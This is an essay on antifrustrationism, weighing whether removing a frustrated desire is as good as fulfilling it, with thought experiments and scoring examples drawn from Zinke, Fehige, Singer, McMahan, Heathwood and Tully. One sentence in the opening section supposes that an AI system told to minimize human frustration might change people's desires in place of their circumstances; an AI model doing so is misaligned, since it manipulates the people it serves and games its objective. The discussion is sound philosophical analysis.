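# Reducing frustration by changing desires instead of satisfying them

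## Two ways to end a frustrated desire

A frustrated desire is a desire for something that is not the case. The frustration can end if the world changes to match the desire, or if the desire changes to match the world. Suppose Ann has a banana but wants an apple. A friend could bring her an apple or, if there were some way to do it, make her want the banana instead. Either way, Ann would have what she wants.

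The example comes from the philosopher Alexandra Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, which also gives a harder case. Ben is starving to death. One could give him food or try to make him want to die. Hardly anyone would think that talking Ben into wanting death helps him. Yet it is hard to say what is wrong with it if the aim is only to leave people without frustrated desires, and some moral theories come close to setting that aim. The main one is antifrustrationism, the view that a frustrated preference is bad and that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. The problem is also practical, since people train themselves to want less, and for an AI system instructed to minimize human frustration, changing people might be easier than changing their circumstances.

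### Preferences and what satisfies them

A preference is an attitude in favour of something being the case. Philosophers in this debate generally use "preference" and "desire" interchangeably, although in everyday speech preferring involves a comparison. Christoph Fehige, the philosopher who named antifrustrationism, connects the two uses in the entry "Preferences" in the *Encyclopedia of Social Theory* (2006), where he says that preferring one state of affairs to another means desiring it more strongly, or favouring it.

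On most theories, the object of a desire is a state of affairs, not a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She wants to drink some soon, so owning a cup of tea without drinking it, or drinking one in ten years, would not satisfy her desire. It also matters whether a person wants something for its own sake or as a means. If Ann wants an apple only because she is hungry, a banana will do, and she doesn't need to get an apple or change her desire. The choice between satisfying her desire and changing it arises only if she wants the apple for its own sake.

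A preference is satisfied if what the person prefers is the case, and frustrated if it is not. In Zinke's formal version, a person's preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p*. This condition does not require the person to feel or know anything. If a woman wants her brother's plane to have landed safely, and it has, her desire is satisfied even if she doesn't know it yet and is still afraid. If a man wants his father's letters to survive, and they burned last night, his desire is frustrated even if he hasn't found out. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) treats this as the standard understanding within the desire-fulfillment theory of well-being, according to which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.

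So comforting people does not end their frustration in this sense. A sedative might calm the man when he learns about the fire, and a lie might keep him from learning about it, but the letters would still be burned and he would still want them. The mismatch is between the desire and the facts, so one of them has to change (or both, as Zinke notes).

This separation from feeling is part of what draws philosophers to preferences. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences: An Introduction and a Short Bibliography*, point out an awkward consequence of hedonism, the view that welfare is pleasure. It implies that we would do people a favour by connecting them to a pleasure machine for life without telling them. Someone who judges welfare by preferences instead can object that most people do not want this. But Fehige and Wessels also ask whether a rational person who cares about satisfying preferences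 would have to welcome a brainwashing that left her in love with every feature of the world, "murder and hamburgers included". That objection isn't available here, because after the brainwashing she would want things exactly as they are.

How to remove a desire depends on what a desire is, which philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. A rival theory holds that it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. A man might no longer be willing to try to win back his former wife, even if he thought he would succeed, yet still feel a pang whenever he remembers that she is gone. He has lost the desire according to the action-based theory, but on the pleasure-based theory he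 still has it and it is still frustrated. Philosophers also disagree about whether a desire persists when it is not on someone's mind. Most people would say that a wish for new skates that surfaces now and then over several months persists in between, in which case distracting someone from a desire does not remove it. Some philosophers, however, recognise only desires that are active at the moment.

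Desires also differ in strength, which is usually measured by influence on action. If Ann cannot satisfy two desires at once, she is disposed to act on the stronger one, other things being equal. Decision theorists also derive numbers from a person's willingness to gamble. Suppose Ann likes apples best, then oranges, then bananas, and is indifferent between an orange for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of a banana. If we set the banana at 0 and the apple at 1, the orange is at 0.8, so the step from banana to orange matters four times as much to her as the step from orange to apple. This scale applies only to Ann, and Fehige and Wessels warn that we are a long way from showing how such numbers could be compared between people. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to add up the frustration of a whole population. The role of strength within one life is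 less controversial. Heathwood reports that most desire theorists agree that frustrating a stronger desire is worse, and it follows that weakening a frustrated desire makes things less bad even if the desire never quite disappears.

Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences, called second-order preferences. Philosophers have paid attention to them largely because of Harry Frankfurt, who argued that the capacity to form them is what makes someone a person. A smoker may want not to want cigarettes. Other second-order preferences favor keeping a desire. Zinke imagines Ann as a teenager who longs to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that longing. Anyone who removed the longing but left the rest of her mind alone would frustrate her desire not to have it interfered with.

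### Direction of fit

If Ann believes there is an apple in the bowl, and there is only a banana, her belief is mistaken and she should correct it. If she *wants* there to be an apple in the bowl, and there is only a banana, she has made no mistake, and the obvious response is to change what is in the bowl. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief, like a statement, is true if it matches the world, whereas people fulfil a desire, like a command, by making the world match it.

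The comparison between beliefs and desires is easier to grasp than to state precisely. On a normative reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. On a causal reading, the world tends to produce true beliefs in us, while desires tend to produce a world that satisfies them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of a coming consensus. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) includes the idea that the world should conform to our desires among the dogmas that should be reconsidered.

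On the causal reading of direction of fit, desires usually lead people to change the world. This doesn't show that making Ann want the banana is the wrong way round, because a desire that someone has removed stops having that effect. On the normative reading, the world ought to match people's desires. That would give a real objection to changing Ann's desire, but it is a strong claim. Another of Zinke's characters, Cen, desires to torture a cat, and few would say that the world ought to satisfy that desire.

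A more modest claim does seem right. While Ann wants the apple, losing that desire doesn't get her what she wants, because wanting an apple is different from wanting to have no unmet wants. Whether this matters morally depends on whether a moral theory should judge the change from her standpoint beforehand or consider only the frustration that remains afterwards.

### Antifrustrationism and the views around it

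Antifrustrationism comes from Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Fehige assumes that the value of a world depends only on which preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference at all. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes. The passage also appears in *Antifrustrationism*, a short summary by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering.

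The natural alternative to antifrustrationism is the symmetric view, on which satisfied preferences add value and frustrated ones subtract it. Heathwood describes the desire-fulfillment theory in this form, with stronger desires bringing more benefit when satisfied and more harm when frustrated. On the symmetric view, someone who loves apples and has plenty is better off, at least in that respect, than someone who has never cared for them. An antifrustrationist would say the two are equally well off in that respect.

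Negative preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that we should minimize preference frustration, whereas ordinary preference utilitarians want to maximize preference satisfaction. Antifrustrationism is closely related, but it is a theory of value, about which outcomes are better than others, rather than a theory of right action, about what people ought to do. Fehige argues for antifrustrationism first and only then begins to turn it into moral principles.

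Fehige and Wessels describe consequentialism, the view that we ought to bring about the best world we can, as the usual link between value and action. Someone can accept antifrustrationism and reject consequentialism. She might hold, for example, that people have a right not to be tampered with, which forbids altering Ann's desires even if the outcome would be just as good as one in which Ann gets her apple. A negative preference utilitarian cannot add such a right without giving up her theory, which holds that the amount of frustration determines what we ought to do. So the claim that two outcomes are equally good does not by itself permit anyone to bring about either of them. It does rule out one objection to removing a desire, that doing so leaves the person worse off than fulfilling it would.

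Much of the debate about Fehige's view concerns birth and death, because creating a person is the most extreme way of creating preferences. Fehige and Wessels also mention advertising. If a satisfied preference is better than none, then other things being equal, a company that makes people crave a new drink and then sells it to them has done them some good. On Fehige's view, the company has only exposed them to the risk of wanting the drink and not getting it.

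### Extinguishing, editing and implanting

There are several ways to change what a person wants, and the theories do not treat them all alike. Extinguishing a preference means removing it without replacing it, as when Ann stops caring about apples. Editing means changing a preference's strength or its object. Her friend might weaken her craving for an apple to a faint inclination, or replace it with a desire for the banana in her hand. Implanting means creating a preference the person did not have. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's, which Zinke quotes. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and promises you enough of the drug to satisfy that desire at once every day for the rest of your life.

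On the symmetric view, each of those mornings counts in favour of the injection, but on antifrustrationism they have no value, and a single missed delivery would make the arrangement bad overall. This is a point in Fehige's favour, since most people would not be grateful for the injection.

Antifrustrationism looks less attractive when a desire is extinguished rather than satisfied. Zinke illustrates this with another thought experiment, about a preference adjustment machine. The machine first deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever happens to be the case, including that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, if it did. A symmetric theorist who wants as much satisfaction as possible has a reason to use both steps. An antifrustrationist has a reason to use only the first, because deletion alone brings frustration to zero.

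Disqualifying preferences with a suspicious origin might block such results when a desire is implanted, but it is little help when one is extinguished. Fehige and Wessels list drugs, brainwashing, disease and an unfair upbringing among the standard examples of such origins, and they add that the standards for what they call fishiness are debatable. If a drug-induced desire does not count, satisfying it earns no credit. Extinguishing a desire, however, leaves no new desire to disqualify. And an antifrustrationist already gives no credit for satisfied desires, so discounting the suspicious ones does not change her total.

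None of these terms refers to a method, and the methods can be innocent. In one of Zinke's examples, teenage Ann has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't fix. Her parents might encourage her interest in painting until she forgets about the pop business, which most people would call good parenting. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so one of them has to change their preference if neither is to be frustrated. Zinke concludes that changing what people want is sometimes right, at least from a utilitarian perspective, and that the hard part is distinguishing these cases from the machine. She doubts that anyone can do this by considering preference satisfaction alone.

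In both of her benign cases, fulfilment is out of reach, but someone could supply the apple or Ben's meal at a price. If changing the desire costs less, a person who values fulfilment for its own sake can still explain why the apple is worth buying. It is less clear what reason an antifrustrationist, who thinks only frustration counts, has to fulfil a desire when removing it is easier.

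## Why antifrustrationism scores removing a desire and fulfilling it alike

Any reason an antifrustrationist has to fulfil a desire is equally a reason to remove it, at least as far as the desire itself goes. Ann ends up with a satisfied preference if her friend brings her the apple, and with no preference if she stops caring about apples. Fehige considers these two outcomes equally good, other things being equal.

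Scoring the removal of a desire the same as its fulfilment applies Fehige's doctrine to a case it does not explicitly cover. The doctrine compares worlds by the preferences they contain and leaves open how those preferences came about. To extend it to a desire that someone already has, we need a momentary count, which totals frustration at each moment using only the preferences people hold then. If Ann stops wanting an apple, her desire for it no longer counts. This is the simplest way to count, though it is open to dispute whether a desire should drop out of the total so easily.

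### The scoring rule

Suppose each preference has a strength, which is a positive number. Total frustration is the sum of the strengths of all frustrated preferences, so satisfied preferences and absent ones both contribute zero. On the symmetric view, the score is the total strength of satisfied preferences minus the total strength of frustrated ones.

Take a woman called Dana, who has three preferences. She wants her daughter to be well, with strength 5, and her daughter is well. She wants to live by the sea, with strength 3, but lives inland. She also wants to speak Portuguese, with strength 2, and can't. Her total frustration is 3 + 2 = 5, and her symmetric score is 5 − 5 = 0. Here are four things that someone might do about it:

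| Intervention | Total frustration | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Fulfil both frustrated preferences | 0 | 10 |
| Extinguish both frustrated preferences | 0 | 5 |
| Extinguish all three preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Extinguish both frustrated preferences and implant one of strength 20 that the Earth have a single moon | 0 | 25 |

An antifrustrationist is indifferent between the four interventions. Dana can have her house and speak Portuguese, stop wanting both, or stop wanting anything, including that her daughter be well. A symmetric theorist ranks fulfilling the first two desires above extinguishing them and sees no improvement in extinguishing all three desires, but she ranks the moon intervention above all the other interventions.

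The symmetric view's two verdicts both depend on how much a satisfied preference adds to the score. Suppose that a satisfied preference of strength *s* adds *a* × *s* and a frustrated one subtracts *b* × *s*. Fulfilling a frustrated preference then gains (*a* + *b*) × *s*, while extinguishing it gains only *b* × *s*, so fulfilment is better by *a* × *s*. Implanting a satisfied preference of strength *t* gains *a* × *t*. If *a* is greater than zero, fulfilment beats extinguishing, but implanting is also worthwhile, and implanting a strong enough preference beats fulfilment. If *a* is zero, as antifrustrationists believe, implanting gains nothing and fulfilment gains no more than extinguishing. Adjusting *a* therefore cannot make Dana's house by the sea count for something and her interest in the moon count for nothing. That requires a rule that depends on which desires Dana had to begin with.

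The symmetric view also offers less protection against changing people's desires than the table suggests. If someone replaced Dana's wish for the sea with an equally strong wish to live where she lives now, her symmetric score would rise by 6, just as it would if she got the house. A symmetric theorist can therefore use the score to object to leaving Dana with fewer desires, but not to replacing her desires with ones that are easier to satisfy.

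Fulfilling a desire and removing it score the same as long as a satisfied preference counts for exactly as much as an absent one. This holds whether one simply adds up frustrations, gives extra weight to strong preferences, or considers only the worst frustration in each life. It also doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, since both options end the same frustration in the same person.

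Removing a desire and fulfilling it score alike only if other things are equal, and often they aren't. If it takes two years to find a house, Dana spends two years wanting one, whereas losing the desire might take an afternoon. A satisfied preference can also become frustrated later. If there is a 10% chance that Dana's daughter will fall ill, keeping the preference for her health creates an expected frustration of 0.5 that removing it would avoid. So an antifrustrationist who considered only Dana's preferences would have a slight reason to remove this one, even though it is already satisfied. Reasons to keep it have to come from outside Dana's preferences. For example, a mother who doesn't care whether her daughter is well may neglect her, and then the daughter's preferences will be frustrated.

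### Why a satisfied preference might be worth nothing

All of this rests on the premise that satisfied preferences add no value. Fehige's best-known example in support of it is about a woman called Kate. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her new wish comes true at once, yet it's hard to believe we have done her a favour.

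Parfit's story of the addictive drug, with its guaranteed morning dose, supports the same conclusion, but Kate's case has fewer complications. Someone might object to the drug because addiction is degrading or because the addict depends on her supplier. Kate depends on nobody and will never need another pill. The only change is that she has one more desire, and it is satisfied.

But Kate's wish is also rather pointless, which may be influencing us. Other new desires look like benefits. If a friend introduces you to a dish or a hobby that you come to love, she seems to have done you some good. An antifrustrationist can reply that you already wanted to enjoy your meals and your evenings, so the new desire helped to satisfy old ones. This is often true, but it's less convincing in the case of someone who cares about very little. Most of us would think such a person is missing something, and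 would hope she found things to care about even if she had no such hope herself.

Peter Singer arrived at a similar premise from a different problem. In *Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, he argued that animals with no awareness of themselves are replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if you also bring into existence another whose life will contain at least as much good. He thought persons are different because a person usually wants to go on living, and killing her frustrates that desire. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, describes a challenge that the legal philosopher Herbert Hart raised in a review. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too. A preference utilitarian who simply adds up satisfaction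 would have to allow killing one person to create another whose desire to live was just as strong and just as likely to be satisfied.

Singer answered with what he called the debit view of preferences. He observed that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, a new desire is a privation, and we welcome it only if it helps us get something we already want. Creating an unsatisfied preference is like entering a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. Creating a person with desires and then satisfying them therefore doesn't make up for frustrating the desires of the person who was killed. When people work up an appetite before a good dinner, Singer could say that they do so because they already want the pleasure of the meal.

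The debit view answers Hart's question about new preferences, but removing a desire might cancel the debit just as satisfying it does. McMahan allows in a parenthesis that ceasing to have a frustrated desire might perhaps end the privation. If it does, the debit view doesn't protect someone like Ben, who could first be talked out of his desire to live. Letting him die would then no longer frustrate the desire that, according to Singer, set him apart from a replaceable animal.

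Another argument for the premise does not rely on examples. It starts from the thought that a preference gives grounds for complaint about an outcome only if the preference exists in that outcome and someone could have satisfied it better. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: Ann wants an apple and gets it, she wants one and doesn't get it, or she doesn't want one. If apples are available, only the outcome in which she goes without gives grounds for complaint, so we should choose one of the other two. Suppose also that permissible outcomes are better than impermissible ones, and that how two outcomes compare never depends on which other outcomes are available. Then not wanting an apple is better than wanting one in vain, even when no apples are available.

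This argument is weakest at the end. If there are no apples, nobody could have satisfied Ann's preference better, so the original thought gives no grounds for complaint about her going without. The conclusion then depends entirely on the added assumption. Even where apples are available, the argument establishes only that there is nothing to complain about in either getting an apple or not wanting one, not that the two are equally good.

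Handfield (2011), in *Absent Desires*, argues that a satisfied desire and the absence of that desire are incommensurate, other things being equal. Neither is better, and they aren't equally good either. Antifrustrationism treats them as exactly equal, so any small advantage settles the choice between them. If making Ann forget about the apple would save her friend a ten-minute walk, an antifrustrationist should conclude that forgetting is better. If the options are incommensurate, the ten minutes need not make forgetting better, and the friend can reasonably go and get the apple.

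So incommensurability blocks the inference that the easier route must be the better one. But it doesn't require the friend to take the walk, and it may be too permissive. John Broome has worried, when discussing the creation of new people, that this sort of neutrality is "greedy" and can cancel out real harms. Suppose making Ann forget also gives her a headache. If forgetting plus a headache is still incommensurate with getting the apple, the headache no longer seems to matter. Handfield argues that the view does not have this problem.

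### Why a frustrated preference might be bad

Antifrustrationists also need frustration to be bad, which some philosophers have questioned. Shelly Kagan points out that if I want something and don't get it, I miss an improvement in my well-being, but missing a good thing isn't obviously the same as suffering a bad one. Antifrustrationists already deny that satisfaction is good, so if frustration isn't bad either, then on their view preferences have no bearing on value at all.

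In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) replies to Kagan by comparing two people on a day without sun. One wants it to be sunny, and the other doesn't care. The person who wants sun seems worse off, and since the indifferent person is neither well nor badly off in this respect, something about wanting sun in vain must be bad in its own right. Heathwood claims only that frustration is a plausible candidate for what is bad, not that the comparison proves it. Heathwood is addressing philosophers who think that satisfaction is good, but the comparison works just as well for those who don't. It also compares keeping a frustrated desire with extinguishing it, in a case so ordinary that nobody would think of manipulation. We seem to rely on the same judgment when we tell a friend not to set her heart on good weather.

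However, we may just be imagining one of these people as disappointed. Suppose she is in a windowless room and happily but wrongly believes that the sun is out. Her desire for sun is still frustrated, but it is much less clear that she would be better off not caring.

Heathwood tentatively favours a different account, on which the basic bad is aversion satisfaction, or being averse to something that is the case. On this account, wanting to live by the sea and not doing so needn't be bad for Dana unless she is also averse to living where she does. If satisfaction is good, as Heathwood assumes, this would be an improvement, because removing a frustrated desire that involved no aversion would achieve nothing, while fulfilling it would still benefit Dana. The change doesn't help if satisfaction is worth nothing, because an antifrustrationist who restated her theory in terms of aversions would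 still have two ways to deal with each one. She could remove the thing Dana minds or make Dana stop minding it.

### Which view overrides existing desires more?

Antifrustrationists sometimes claim that their view respects what people already want better than the symmetric view does. Suppose Dana has a preference of strength 3 for a house by the sea. We can either get her the house or leave her inland and implant an already satisfied preference about the moon, of strength 10. Leaving aside her other preferences, the house scores 3 on the symmetric view and the implant scores 10 − 3 = 7, so a symmetric theorist would choose the implant. An antifrustrationist would choose the house, because it leaves no frustration, while the implant leaves 3.

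Antifrustrationism can also favor frustrating an existing desire. Suppose that life by the sea would make Dana long, with strength 4, for a boat she could never afford. Keeping her inland then involves less frustration, 3 instead of 4. But here her desire for the house is overridden to prevent a frustration she would really have if she moved, whereas in the moon case it is overridden to create a satisfaction she would never have missed. This difference seems important, especially for people who were attracted to preference-based theories because they let individuals decide what matters in their own lives. If new satisfied preferences have no value, then no number of them can compensate Dana for frustrating the preferences she has, including any wish to be left alone.

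But this advantage is limited to cases in which someone creates desires. If the choice is between Dana getting the house and extinguishing her wish for it, the symmetric view favours the house by 3 to 0, while an antifrustrationist sees a tie. Extinguishing her concern for her daughter is a loss of 5 on the symmetric view and no loss to an antifrustrationist. So both theories override existing desires: a symmetric theorist may sacrifice them to make room for new satisfactions, and an antifrustrationist, who won't do that, will still accept their removal when nothing is gained in return.

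The same contrast appears in the preference adjustment machine. Zinke imagines everyone connected to it, so that each person's only desire, held as strongly as possible, is for the world to be as it is. She adds that the machine is just as counterintuitive if it can only redirect existing preferences, not create new ones. For an antifrustrationist, the machine's first step, deleting preferences, is enough.

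That would be more modest for some people. Dana would lose her interest in the sea and in Portuguese while staying devoted to her daughter. But the people with the strongest claim to help would lose the most of themselves, because the machine would remove more of a person's desires the worse her life was going. It would barely change someone who already had nearly everything she wanted, but would leave someone whose every desire was frustrated wanting nothing at all.

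### Wanting nothing

Some people seem to have lost all their desires, and their condition is not enviable. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, discusses anhedonia, a symptom of depression that can reduce both a person's motivation to do things and her pleasure in them. These effects can reinforce each other, because as she enjoys an activity less, she looks forward to it less, and after a while she has no wish to do it. Usually this affects only some of what a person cares about. But Tully quotes the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's description of some prisoners in the Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks and no longer got up for roll call, for food or to wash. Threats had no effect on them, and they accepted punishment without seeming to feel it.

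If these prisoners had no desires, none of their desires was frustrated. A theory on which welfare depends only on a person's current desires therefore cannot explain why they were badly off. It also implies that a beating would not have made them worse off and that liberation would not have benefited them. Tully concludes that we should reject desire theories of welfare altogether.

Tully's argument is about desire theories in general, but it is especially damaging to antifrustrationism. A symmetric theorist can say that the prisoners had lost a great deal, since zero is much lower than the score of a flourishing life, and that they would gain by coming to want things and getting them. For an antifrustrationist, zero is the best possible score, so recovery could not improve a prisoner's score, and regaining even one desire that remained frustrated would make it worse.

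Defenders of desire theories might reply that a depressed person often wishes she still wanted things, so a second-order preference is frustrated even if no others are. Tully agrees that this happens in milder cases, but points out that animals and small children can be depressed too, probably without having wishes about their own desires. Another reply appeals to what the person would want for herself if she were fully informed and rational. Tully doubts that this helps, because information and reasoning have to work on existing desires. Someone who doesn't care about being freed will not start to care just because he learns that the war is about to end.

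A more promising reply is that depression masks desires without destroying them. When people recover, most of their old desires return, which would be surprising if they had to rebuild them from nothing. If so, the prisoners still wanted to be free, and their desire was frustrated. Tully answers that many desires don't return, that recovery is slow enough for people to rebuild some of them, and that masked desires don't seem to affect well-being in the way this reply requires. If depression has taken away your taste for lasagna, once your favourite food, and a friend who doesn't know this cooks it for you, it's hard to see how you benefit from eating it without pleasure.

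It seems fair to object that an example about a plate of lasagna shows little about whether a prisoner wants to be free. The masking reply may well be correct for many depressed people, but it can't cover everyone. Tully notes that brain damage might destroy whatever underlies a person's desires, leaving nothing to be masked. The reply also doesn't help with Dana, since we simply suppose that someone has extinguished all three of her preferences. An antifrustrationist could still insist that such people are no worse off than anybody else, while agreeing that whoever did this to them may have committed a terrible wrong. Tully is convinced that this is too much to accept, but admits to having no decisive argument against it.

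### Can life be good if satisfaction is worth nothing?

If removing every desire is as good as fulfilling every desire, then a life in which every preference is satisfied is no better for the person than never having been born, and a single frustrated preference would make it worse. Someone drinking a decent wine, for example, might slightly prefer a finer one. If nothing besides avoiding frustration has value, an antifrustrationist has to regard the drinker as worse off than someone who never existed. Fehige accepts such conclusions, as does David Benatar, who is known for arguing that coming into existence is always a harm, but few other philosophers do.

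McMahan thinks this is a decisive objection to the debit view, and he traces the mistake to Singer's example of thirst. Following Bernard Williams, he distinguishes conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire, as the desire for water usually is, matters only if the person is going to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a book or to see one's children grow up, gives a person a reason to go on living. McMahan accepts that satisfying conditional desires only keeps things from going badly, as the debit view holds, but he argues that acquiring and satisfying categorical desires has to count as a positive good.

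McMahan's argument starts from the fact that we are born with no desires. We first acquire conditional desires, and categorical ones only as we mature. If well-being is a matter of preferences, and every new desire is a privation whose satisfaction merely brings us back to where we were, then growing up and succeeding at things could never give us positive well-being. McMahan adds that we continually use up our categorical desires by satisfying them, so we need new ones if our lives are to continue to go well. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that people who can gratify every whim without effort tend to be unhappy, because wanting things and working for them is part of happiness.

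This won't persuade someone who has already accepted that life cannot be better than neutral, but it does show what removing desires would involve. The desires that are hardest to fulfil, and therefore the obvious ones to extinguish, will often be categorical. Extinguishing them would be unlike curing a thirst, which is how an antifrustrationist may think of it. If Dana has spent years planning a life by the sea, the wish to live there may be one of the things that keep her going. McMahan himself requires that a person who gains new categorical desires keep a high degree of psychological continuity, since otherwise the change would undermine her reason to care about her own future. Removing such desires wholesale would also threaten that continuity.

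Singer avoided the bleak conclusion by accepting that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, including pleasure and happiness and perhaps also love, friendship and knowledge. This would often break the tie between fulfilling a desire and removing it. Dana, for example, would presumably enjoy living by the sea and would get no similar enjoyment from losing interest in it. But her reason to move would then be the enjoyment, so anything she enjoyed as much inland would do just as well. If she would be equally happy either way, fulfilling her desire would again be no better than removing it.

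McMahan argues that the combination is unstable in any case, because Singer has to say how pleasure weighs against frustrated preferences. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh a frustrated preference, then having children is wrong, since every child will have some frustrated preferences. If enough pleasure can outweigh one, then enough happy new people can outweigh someone's desire to go on living, and Hart's challenge applies again.

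### A bad state or an unmet want

Another objection is that antifrustrationism seems to rely on a list of things that are good or bad for everyone, whether or not a particular person cares about them. People are often drawn to preference-based theories because they want to avoid such a list. The only item on antifrustrationism's list is having a frustrated desire, which counts as bad for Dana even if she has never thought about how many of her desires are frustrated. In structure, the theory resembles a version of hedonism that counts pain as bad but doesn't count pleasure as good.

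The objection also helps explain why antifrustrationism scores fulfilling a desire and removing it alike. If the aim is to get Dana out of a bad state, it makes no difference how she gets out. Similarly, a doctor who can cure an infection with either of two equally safe drugs has no reason to prefer one. Dana's own aim is different, because she wants to live by the sea.

A symmetric theorist cannot consistently raise this objection, because she too has a one-item list, on which the good thing is having satisfied desires. That is why she would give Dana such a strong interest in the moon. An antifrustrationist accused of imposing a foreign standard can also reasonably reply that frustration is never foreign to the person who suffers it, because each frustrated desire concerns something that person wants. This explains well why it matters to Dana now that she lives inland, but it gives her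 no reason to welcome a treatment that would leave her inland and stop her from wanting to leave.

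## Whether a removed desire still counts, and whether a wish to stay unchanged protects people

Suppose Dana accepts such a treatment. For years she hoped to end up by the sea, and now she never will. Is that hope still frustrated?

Whether a removed desire still counts depends on how we total frustration. All the scores so far have used the momentary count, so Dana's wish drops out as soon as she loses it. On the alternative, the lasting count, a preference stays in the total after the person loses it, and is frustrated unless what it was for comes about. Removing Dana's wishes for the sea and for Portuguese then leaves her total at 5 until she has the house and speaks the language. So an antifrustrationist who adopts the lasting count can believe that satisfied preferences are worth nothing and still think it better to fulfil a desire than to remove it.

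The lasting count also affects satisfied preferences, though less. On the momentary count, there is a slight reason to remove Dana's concern for her daughter, because the daughter might fall ill. On the lasting count, there is no such reason, because an illness would frustrate Dana's old preference even if Dana no longer had it. But removing the preference would also do no harm as long as the daughter stayed well.

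### Which past desires could count

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects the argument that a desire that no longer exists can't be frustrated because there is nothing left to frustrate. Someone may want this year to give money to Oxfam next year, but by then have become too selfish to want to. If the money still goes to Oxfam, she gets what she wanted this year. We also understand what it would be to carry out a dead man's wishes.

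*Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (Macintosh, 1993) supports the same conclusion with the example of life insurance. If wanting something always included wanting to still want it when it happened, a father who wanted his family to have enough money after his death would want to be dead and also to be alive to keep wanting it. His preference would be incoherent, and so would buying the policy. But people buy life insurance for good reasons, so a preference can be about a time when nobody holds it any more.

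Some desires stop counting once we lose them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes wanting to swim later, when the moon rises. He may want this only if he still feels like swimming when the time comes. Parfit calls such a desire implicitly conditional on its own persistence, and he thinks we can obviously ignore it once it is past. Many desires for things we expect to enjoy are like this, but some other desires are not. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey, he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that he will soon stop thinking about her, but his desire for her to succeed is not conditional on his continuing to care.

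Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that conditional desires are common, partly because their content would have to be rather complicated. When someone seems to have lost a desire, she may still have it in a weaker form and want something else more. But even if conditional desires are common, they are probably not the ones that matter most here. *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch 2013) quotes the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who observes that preferences expressing ideals don't seem to be conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to be honest wants to be honest even if she later stops caring about honesty.

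The two counts differ only for desires about a time still to come, such as a wish at forty to be living by the sea at sixty. If Dana instead wants, at each moment, to be living by the sea at that moment, each wish is already frustrated once its moment has passed. Neither buying her a house next year nor removing her desire can change that. Plans and ambitions, unlike thirst, are about later times. I will assume that Dana's frustrated wishes are too, and that they are not conditional on her continuing to have them.

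### Wishes people have outgrown

The most obvious problem with counting a desire after it is gone is that people's desires change, and we usually accept the change. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, imagines wanting all his life to hear rock and roll on his 50th birthday. A week before the party his tastes change, and he wants easy listening instead. If the lifelong desire still counted at full strength, his friends ought to play rock and roll even though he no longer wants it. Richard Brandt, who had once defended a desire theory of welfare, gave it up because he saw no satisfactory way to handle such changes. Heathwood's solution is to count a desire as satisfied only if the person gets what they want while they still want it.

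Parfit's example is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, even if other careers came to tempt him. He later lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems that he now has no wish to write. He says most of us would find this hard to believe. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about a device much like Zinke's, raises a similar problem. It concludes that if we judged changes of desire by the desires a person had beforehand, we would have to regard giving up our childhood desires as a huge mistake.

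Other people's past desires are just as problematic. In an example from Rønnow-Rasmussen, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was strongly opposed to selling, but she recently changed her mind and is now mildly in favour. If only the strength of a desire matters, Tom should keep the house because of a wish his sister no longer has, and she will be disappointed.

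A defender of the lasting count might give past desires less weight than present ones. Even a small weight would break the tie between fulfilling a desire and removing it. If past desires counted for a tenth of their strength, extinguishing Dana's two frustrated wishes would leave 0.5 of frustration instead of 0. But if getting Dana her house frustrated somebody else by more than 0.5, removing the wish would still leave less frustration overall. Rønnow-Rasmussen also asks what could justify the discount. If frustrating a preference is bad in itself, it's hard to see why an equally strong preference should matter less because it is in the past.

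### Wishes of the dying

Our attitude to the dead suggests that a desire can still count after it is gone. Suppose a dying man asks his daughter to look after his garden, and she agrees. Most people think she would wrong him by letting a developer have it the day after he dies. On the momentary count, though, his preference ends when he dies, and nothing she does afterwards can frustrate it.

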